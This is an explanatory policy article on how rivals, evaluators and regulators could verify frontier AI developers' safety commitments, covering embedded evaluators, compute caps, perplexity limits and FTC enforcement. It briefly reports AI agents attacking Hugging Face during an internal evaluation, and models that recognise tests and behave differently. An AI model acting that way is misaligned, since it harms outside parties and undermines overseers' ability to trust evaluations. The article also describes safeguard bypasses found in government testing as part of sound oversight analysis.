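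In its updated review, METR (2026) took into account the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the report, but still found the argument inadequate. None of the reported terms at either company requires the developer to satisfy the evaluator before releasing a model. The Accord leaves the follow-up to the company's own board committee.

### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six researchers will spend most of their time just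 keeping up with the documents.

Six evaluators can sometimes catch a broken commitment without reading all of a company's internal records. Suppose they can examine a random 2% of them. If a breach leaves a trace in only one record, they have a 2% chance of finding it. If it leaves traces in 50 records, their chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. These numbers are invented, and the evaluators would also have to recognise the trace. But the example suggests that a small team could often catch a company that repeatedly skips a promised test, and would probably miss a single lapse.

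The calculation works only if the evaluators choose the records. If the company chooses the 2%, it can leave out all 50. METR's freedom to look around inside Anthropic may therefore matter more than the size of its team. OpenAI's advance approval of interviewees is a bigger weakness than Apollo's equally small team.

A test may reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere, and more staff would not solve that problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make sure results meant much outside the settings tested. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes assessments that apply independent methods from those that examine how a developer reached its own conclusions. The second kind can establish fairly firmly that a company ran its tests and reported them honestly,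 even if nobody knows whether those tests would expose a dangerous model.

### Government tests before release

Governments tested models before any developer let evaluators work inside the company. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their published results included some failures, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. For example, the model completed 36% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and the testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

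The institutes, which have since changed their names, continued to test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them, but after further work they combined the flaws with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. If a developer had given them only a few days, the testers might have reported their first conclusion.

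A test before release applies only to the version the government had. When OpenAI prepared GPT-5.5 for release in 2026, it said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. The UK institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. A promise to let the government test "the model" should therefore specify the version customers will use.

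Pre-release tests also come too late if a model causes harm while it is still inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. An embedded evaluator might have seen the attack, but a government tester waiting for a release candidate would not have.

New testing agreements followed in May 2026, and President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June. The White House did not publish the order's framework. Officials may know exactly what a developer has agreed to and whether it complied, but nobody else can compare its conduct with the terms. Secrecy is reasonable for the details of a biological weapons test, but it is much harder to justify for the number of days a developer must allow for testing, since knowing that number would not help an attacker.

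### Rivals that test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, an arrangement that needs neither a government nor an independent evaluator. OpenAI called it a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation, and both companies published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some concerning behaviour, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models generally respected the order of priority among instructions but did less well against attempts to bypass their trained safeguards. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, the companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests.

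A competitor has the expertise for such tests and a commercial reason to look for faults. It also has a reason to be gentle, because its own models will be tested next. Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly credible because the praise helped a rival, but its criticisms could in principle reflect competition as much as evidence. Outsiders can reduce this doubt by repeating the tests, at least where a company has published its method.

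Neither company examined the other's security, unreleased models or compliance with its safety framework. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 improved on its tested models, and Anthropic said the same of Opus 4.1, but the exercise didn't check either claim. Mutual tests can therefore show whether a released model behaves as its developer claims, but not whether the developer ran the pre-release tests it promised.

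### Which promises each route can verify

| Route | What it can verify | Who gets the answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR's terms at Anthropic | Whether the company follows its stated safety practices, including internally | The public, apart from redactions |
| Anthropic's first tier | Claims on one defined subject | Anthropic, and the public if Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI's November agreements | Claims about particular models, tests and training runs | OpenAI, and the public in part |
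| External auditor under the Accord | Whether controls operate as the company intends | A committee of the company's board |
| Government tests before release | What one version can do and how well its safeguards hold | The government and the developer; the public if they publish |
| Mutual tests | How a released model behaves | The rival, and the public if the companies publish |

Only someone with broad access to a developer's records and staff could check its promise to monitor all its internal agents. Of the arrangements in the table, only METR's at Anthropic clearly provides that access and also lets the public learn the result. An auditor under the Accord might examine the same monitoring, but a rival would not learn the findings unless the company chose to release the report.

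Developers need that answer if each will keep its promise only while its rivals keep theirs. METR is unusually well placed to provide it because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could in principle report that both had run the promised tests without telling either anything about the other's models. For now, its work at OpenAI centres on one training run, so it can't make that comparison. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but if the rule covered whole organisations as well as individuals, each developer would have to trust an evaluator other than its own to report on its rival.

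## How a limit on training or pace could be measured

An evaluator inside a developer can confirm that the developer ran a promised test. A pacing agreement would be harder to verify, because the evaluator would have to confirm that the developer had not used any of its computers to train a model beyond an agreed limit.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers (later 1,386) said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies said the world would or might need such tools.

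The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a pause. The statement also doesn't propose a unit for measuring the pace. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In a 4 September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers went further and called on the developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

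### Why a limit is harder to check than a duty to publish

If developer A promises to publish a report with each release, its rival B can look for the report on release day. But if A promises not to train a model above a certain size, B needs to know months before release whether A is complying. By the time A releases an oversized model, it has already gained the lead that the agreement was meant to prevent.

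B also needs to know about A's other training runs, since A could respect the limit in the run it shows inspectors and break it in another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the developer has accurately declared how it uses its AI chips, and that there are no undeclared uses.

The parties first have to choose what to measure. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Capability is what matters, but it is hard to measure reliably. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out an ability. Most proposals therefore limit something easier to count.

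### A cap on computing

The simplest candidate is the number of operations a developer's chips perform to train a model:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the developer uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

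Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have to stop after about 29 days.

An inspector can count the chips on site and take their speed from the manufacturer's specifications, though the agreement has to specify the numerical precision, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. The share of capacity used and the length of the training run come from the developer's own logs. If the developer were using 50% of capacity, it would reach the cap after 23 days. An inspector who relied on a false figure of 40% would let it train for almost six days too long.

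Even an accurate sum covers only the chips the inspector knows about. With 20,000 hidden chips of the same kind, a developer would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days while its declared computers stayed under the cap. It could rent the hidden chips through another company.

A developer could also evade the cap by splitting the work. If the cap applies to each run, the developer can train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, save it and start a "new" run from the saved copy. Drafters can prevent this by applying the cap to every operation that contributed to the final model, including those spent on earlier versions. Splitting a run between sites is harder to prevent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites would match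 the 100,000 chips in the example, so an exemption for small data centres could defeat the cap.

Better algorithms weaken a cap without anyone breaking it. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, 10²⁶ operations will produce a model that used to require twice as many. The signatories would have to halve the cap to compensate, but the company that invented the method has a strong incentive to keep it secret. Inspectors are also unlikely to find the research behind it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of their day, took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

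A cap might cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning and behaviour, which can add a great deal of capability. Including this stage in the cap makes the count harder, because the model spends much of it generating answers, which an inspector could mistake for ordinary service to customers.

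### Accounting for the remaining chips

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a way to rule out a hidden training run on known chips. The developer keeps a register of what each chip did, and a verifier checks it, for instance by repeating some of the declared work. The developer then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

In the example, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million chip-hours at 40% use, so to rule out a hidden run of that size, the developer must account for at least 147 million, or 68% of the total. Over a full year, the same chips provide 876 million chip-hours, and the developer would have to account for 92% of them because it could spread a hidden run over all twelve months.

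A verifier should also assume that a company breaking the limit would use its chips efficiently. At 60% utilization, the forbidden run needs only 46 million chip-hours, and the share of its chip-hours that the company must account for over the year rises to 95%. A company with more chips would have to account for an even larger share, and it would have to explain its customer traffic and failed experiments as well as its training runs.

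### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

In September 2026 Pachocki argued that no developer had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he called for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

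Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln(p). Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model predicts the next token about as well as a random guess among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If the loss falls to 1.9, perplexity falls to 6.7. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

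OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the average loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's main test text, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants a limit on perplexity mainly because nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't thought of.

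A perplexity limit would solve several problems with a compute cap. Perplexity is measured on the model itself, so a developer that used hidden chips, split its run or found a better algorithm would still get a lower perplexity. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred it to compute for this reason, though he wasn't sure that it was exactly the right metric. Developers can also estimate a large run's final loss from smaller runs, so they would usually know in advance whether it would cross the limit.

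But the evaluator can measure only the models it receives. A developer could submit one model and withhold a better one, so verifying a perplexity limit still requires looking for undeclared training.

### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens with different software, known as tokenisers, and this changes the score. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text:

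| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Average loss per token | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model B predicts the text better than Model A because its total loss is smaller. Its perplexity is higher only because it makes fewer predictions, each covering more text. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this distortion, and dividing again by ln 2 converts the result into bits per byte.

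Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested using bits per byte for future comparisons. In the meantime, Microsoft used OpenAI's test text, with permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. The two companies' figures are comparable because they use the same tokeniser. Suleyman put the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the first sign that competitors could share such a measure, but Microsoft ran the test itself and no outsider is known to have checked the result.

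The choice of test text matters too. OpenAI used its internal code, and Pachocki admits that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. If that code became the common test, a company that trained on less code would reach the limit later, even if its model were better at biology.

A limit would also reverse the usual incentive to do well on a test, because a company that wanted to keep scaling would prefer a bad score. It could worsen its score by removing from its training data anything that resembled the test text, so the evaluator would need to keep the text secret and cover many subjects.

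Later training is a bigger problem, because perplexity tracks only pre-training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in that period. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover later training, but he doesn't specify them.

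Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal gains. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, but nobody knows how far above. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 may therefore matter much more than the fall from 0.99 to 0.91, although both are 0.08.

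### What the proposal leaves open

Pachocki's limit would last until developers reached a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to the systems that monitor a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The proposal also has no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The missing milestone is as serious as the missing number, because even an exact limit of 0.70 would restrain nobody if each developer could decide for itself that its monitoring was good enough.

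Sam Altman backed the proposal and suggested that companies discuss it as part of establishing the standards they promised in the White House Accord. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many possible pacing schemes and hoped other companies would publish their own perplexity figures.

Anthropic hadn't done so when thezvi reviewed the replies. It prefers capability tests, though thezvi complains that it has not named a concrete alternative. It may also have stayed silent for legal reasons, because it had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so a rival could reasonably conclude that it had not yet promised to slow down.

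### Which methods are ready

Researchers have studied verification mostly with treaties in mind, where a state might use its full resources to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The three that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A state could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. This is a working paper without formal peer review, but Scher and Thiergart also conclude that most of the technical methods they examined need years of research.

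Companies could adopt many of these methods by consent, and Baker and colleagues list voluntary corporate commitments as one way to run pilots.

| Method | Readiness | Could a company adopt it voluntarily? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Ready | Yes, if the data centre's owner agrees |
| Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers | Ready | Yes |
| Signed statements from several employees that no forbidden work is under way | Ready, but weak alone | Yes |
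| AI reviews all code and reports only possible violations | Tools exist, but outsiders can't yet be sure they see all the code | Yes |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably needs minor changes to existing technology | Yes |
| A verifier repeats part of the declared training | Needs research and a data centre both sides trust | As a pilot |
| Network taps and power sensors | Need research | As a pilot |
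| Security features inside chips | Need research and often new chips | Only with the chipmaker |
| National intelligence | Ready | No |

Slowing the connections between groups of chips is one of the more promising technical options. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with everything outside the group. The chips could still be used to answer customers' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but they couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run, which requires chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code. The developer would lose the flexibility to switch those chips quickly to training when customer demand fell.

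A company would also find it harder than a state to hide a large project. Its engineers can resign and talk, and it often depends on outside suppliers for chips, power and buildings. Checks that a government could evade might therefore be enough for an agreement between companies, though Scher and Thiergart largely leave less capable violators to future work.

Developers can support whistleblowing by consent, but their powers are limited. A developer can release its staff from confidentiality so that they can report a hidden training run to an evaluator. It can't offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, as Scher suggests for a treaty, and companies can't issue search warrants against each other.

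A limit on research itself would be the hardest to verify. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 mechanisms that could support such a limit, some of which do more to prevent violations than to detect them. He considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and expects it to get worse as AI systems take over more research, because a hidden project would then need chips but no human experts. Developers could register planned experiments and let auditors read their code, but they would worry that their best ideas might leak to rivals.

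### What rivals could check today

| Limit | Can outsiders check it today? | Access needed | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in one declared run | Yes, approximately | Chip counts, run logs and staff | Size and length of the run |
| Computing used by the whole company | Only in part | Every data centre, rental contract and register of chip use | Total capacity, customer demand and research priorities |
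| Perplexity of a declared base model | Yes, with a common text and bits per byte | The model or a way to run it | Quality of pre-training |
| Research into better algorithms | Mostly not | Code, experiments and staff | The algorithms themselves |

Some evaluators already have part of the access they would need for a perplexity check. According to thezvi, OpenAI is giving Apollo Research selected training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. An evaluator could test such a copy on a secret text with little compute. But OpenAI selects the checkpoints, so a better model could be missing from them.

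Scher and Thiergart describe how a trusted execution environment could protect both sides' secrets during such a test. This is a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The developer would supply its model and the evaluator its text, and neither would see the other's material. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

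The result would still be sensitive. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* calls such figures closely guarded trade secrets, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by thezvi, replies that they can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. That may not hold for other companies, since a company that has fallen behind could lose investors by publishing a score that might bring a leader prestige.

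Rivals don't need each other's exact scores, however. One evaluator with access to every signatory could report only whether the models it tested were within the limit. No evaluator has that access yet, and a joint limit on development is the kind of agreement most exposed to antitrust claims. In the meantime, each company could let its own evaluator run the test and publish a yes or no, without any agreement with a competitor.

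## What happens when a developer breaks or rewrites its commitment

If an evaluator reported that a developer had trained a model past a promised limit, the other signatories couldn't sue. The developer might still face other consequences, depending on who learned of the breach and whether they were able and willing to act.

| Consequence | Who acts | What triggers it | Cost to the company | Has it happened? |
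|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Journalists, researchers, the public | A visible breach or a weaker new policy | Reputation | Often |
| Protest or resignation | Staff | A breach they see from inside | Skilled people, sometimes lost to a rival | Yes |
| Lost business or investment | Customers and investors | A breach that makes the product or the shares look riskier | Revenue or a lower share price | No well-known case |
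| Exclusion | Other signatories or an industry body | A breach that rivals can prove | Shared information and standing | No well-known case |
| A deception claim | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a US state | A misleading public statement | A court order, and fines under some state laws | Yes over safety claims, but not known over a convened text |
| A new law | Legislatures | Doubt that promises are enough | Fines for later breaches | Yes |

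### Critics, staff, customers and rivals

Critics can act fastest, but they need something specific to cite, such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development, and even the computer games magazine PC Gamer covered it, in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic kept the new policy despite the criticism. Bad press probably hurts a company more if it advertises its caution, so a developer that never claimed to be careful may lose less by breaking a commitment.

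Staff can see breaches that outsiders can't. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead that research, resigned in May 2024. He said his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

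Two resignations in September 2026 are less clearly a penalty for a breach, because both people were warning about the industry in general. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, echoed him. Resignations can also make the next breach harder to detect, because the people most likely to object to it have left.

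Customers and investors could penalize a developer the most, but a broken safety promise doesn't always harm them. A bank that uses a developer's model may get a better one if the developer trains past a promised limit. Investors can sue a listed company over materially false statements, though a candid warning makes that harder. The law firm TLT (2026) described Anthropic's warning to investors about the risks of advanced AI as unusually stark. Anyone who bought shares after reading it could hardly claim that the company had hidden those risks.

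Rivals have been reluctant to punish each other. At least four Seoul signatories missed a clear deadline for their safety frameworks and still count as signatories. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the Accord provides no consequences for non-compliance. An expelled developer would lose little if membership brought only duties, but more if members also warned each other about attacks. If the other members also jointly refused to do business with it, they would risk an antitrust claim for a boycott.

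### When a broken promise counts as deception

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. The test doesn't require a contract.

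Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model for 14 days before release, and then sells subscriptions to a model that no outsider has tested. The advertisement is a representation, and a reasonable customer would take it literally. It is material if it is likely to affect a customer's decision to buy, as it might for a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils. If it is material, the FTC could act against the developer, even though no rival could enforce the promise.

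*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's post about the 2023 White House commitments, argues that the FTC can enforce such pledges "for what they are". US states have almost identical powers. Senior officials of each company had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House. But the FTC could hold the companies only to the words they chose, so it couldn't require a minimum number of tests if the text didn't set one.

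Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, thinks the 2026 Accord might qualify too. The companies' lawyers would reply that the words "believe" and "should" in the Accord express an opinion, although its closing statement of commitment is closer to a fact. The FTC would also have to show that the statement mattered to customers. Few people choose a chatbot because the developer's board has a safety committee, but a hospital or a bank might.

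A developer that sincerely makes a promise and later announces it has changed its mind is hard to accuse of deception. The case is much stronger if the developer never meant to keep the promise, or keeps advertising it after abandoning it.

The usual remedy is weak because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It typically negotiates a consent order in which the company agrees not to repeat the deception, and it can seek a fine only if the company breaks that order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011 without a fine, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, largely for violating that settlement. AI developers go through several generations of models in eight years, and a developer that gained a lead by skipping a test would keep that lead.

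Unlike the original promise, a consent order is legally binding and often requires regular outside assessments. But this kind of enforcement also gives developers a reason to promise less, because the FTC can disprove a specific claim such as "14 days" but not a vague one such as "appropriate testing."

### The FTC's inquiry and the state lawsuits

*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September 2026, a day after the Accord was signed. The agency had started work well before the signing, so the timing doesn't show that it was enforcing the Accord. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) relays a report that the inquiry had been under way for months, and notes that the FTC hasn't said whether it has found any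 violation.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that the agency plans to make executives testify. The marketing materials could matter most for a deception claim, because investigators can compare them with the incident records. The inquiry also covers unfair practices, which the FTC can pursue even if a company made no promises.

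Former FTC chair Lina Khan advised taking the inquiry "with a huge grain of salt". In Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*, she says her successor has made clear that President Trump decides what the agency does. If she is right, a developer's risk of punishment depends partly on its relations with the White House, which also hosted the Accord.

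States can sue without the president's approval. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Florida had already filed its own suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices and negligence, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $1 billion.

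Florida is also asking for limits on how OpenAI develops future models, a request that TLT calls unprecedented. These suits concern what OpenAI told the public about its products, and neither is known to rest on a promise made at a convening. But they show that state officials will treat a company's safety statements as claims it must be able to defend.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer that wrote its own promise can usually change it instead of breaking it. Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

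Anthropic (2026) said the capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. The company added that governments had moved slowly and that it might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

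Competition was the other reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

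The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders can easily check whether a report is late, so the reporting requirement is more verifiable than much of the old policy. But the new policy drops the promise that could have cost the company most.

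Critics objected that the pledge was meant for this situation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

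Staff had apparently described the policy in stronger terms. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation about it, Anthropic employees called the RSP an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Both accounts can be true, because someone who relied on what employees said would have missed the notice in the full text that the pledge might be dropped.

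### Clauses that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

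OpenAI's clause resembles the threat that sustains cooperation in a repeated game, since a developer that cuts precautions frees its rival to do the same. But OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release, or one mistaken judgement about a careful release, could lead them all to weaken their requirements.

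Anthropic's new policy commits the company to follow its stricter industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI, by contrast, starts with restraint and may relax it after a rival's lapse. Anthropic's clause needs better verification, because it may never apply unless someone can show that rivals are complying.

### Honest updating and breach

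If a developer learns that its test for biological risk raises false alarms and replaces it with a more accurate one, it is updating its commitment honestly, even if more models pass the new test. A developer that raises a threshold just to release a finished model, as the Seoul text would allow, may also have followed its own amendment rules, but its rivals would be right to treat the change as equivalent to a breach.

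The reason for a change, its timing and what the text allowed all help to distinguish a rewritten commitment from a broken one. New evidence about the risk is a better reason than the difficulty of keeping the promise, because a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep doesn't reassure rivals. A change that applies only to future models is also easier to trust than one that allows the release of a model already waiting.

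By these standards, Anthropic's revision is a mixed case. The policy allowed changes, and the company explained this one publicly and says it acted before reaching the higher levels. It had also learned from experience that the tests were ambiguous. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic acknowledges that in some cases its models had clearly approached the thresholds. The revision probably didn't breach the policy's text, but it showed that a developer can withdraw its most demanding promise as that promise comes close to binding it.

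Frequent revision also makes a promise harder to track. Anthropic lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, all from April and May 2026, though it publishes marked-up comparisons showing what changed. A joint text could require every signatory to publish such comparisons and wait 90 days before any weaker rule takes effect, with no exemption for models already in training.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

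Exclusion would be a more serious threat if developers had to belong to a body that could penalise them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that month that the three companies planned to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

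The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that writes rules for US brokerage firms and checks that the firms follow them. The industry funds FINRA, but its authority comes from federal law.

| Source of force | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for most firms that trade securities for the public | No law requires it |
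| Power to punish | Can fine, suspend or expel a member | Not set out |
| Government supervision | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules, inspects it and reviews its penalties | None planned at launch |

An AI developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models, whereas a broker that FINRA expels generally can't continue in the business. The founders could partly make up for this with a contract. For example, each member could deposit $100 million and forfeit it if an independent panel found a breach. That would be a real penalty, but the commitment would no longer be merely voluntary, and the contract still wouldn't bind developers that refused to join.

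According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order won too little support inside the administration. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that the White House had told the companies to find an industry consensus first. An industry body that works well might therefore win government backing later, as some company representatives hope.

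Even without such backing, the Authority could make promises easier to verify. It would set qualifications for auditors, which the Accord lacks, and write guidelines for reporting incidents. It would also define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice, and an agreed definition would help settle what counts as a breach. The working group was still debating whether the Authority should also test models itself.

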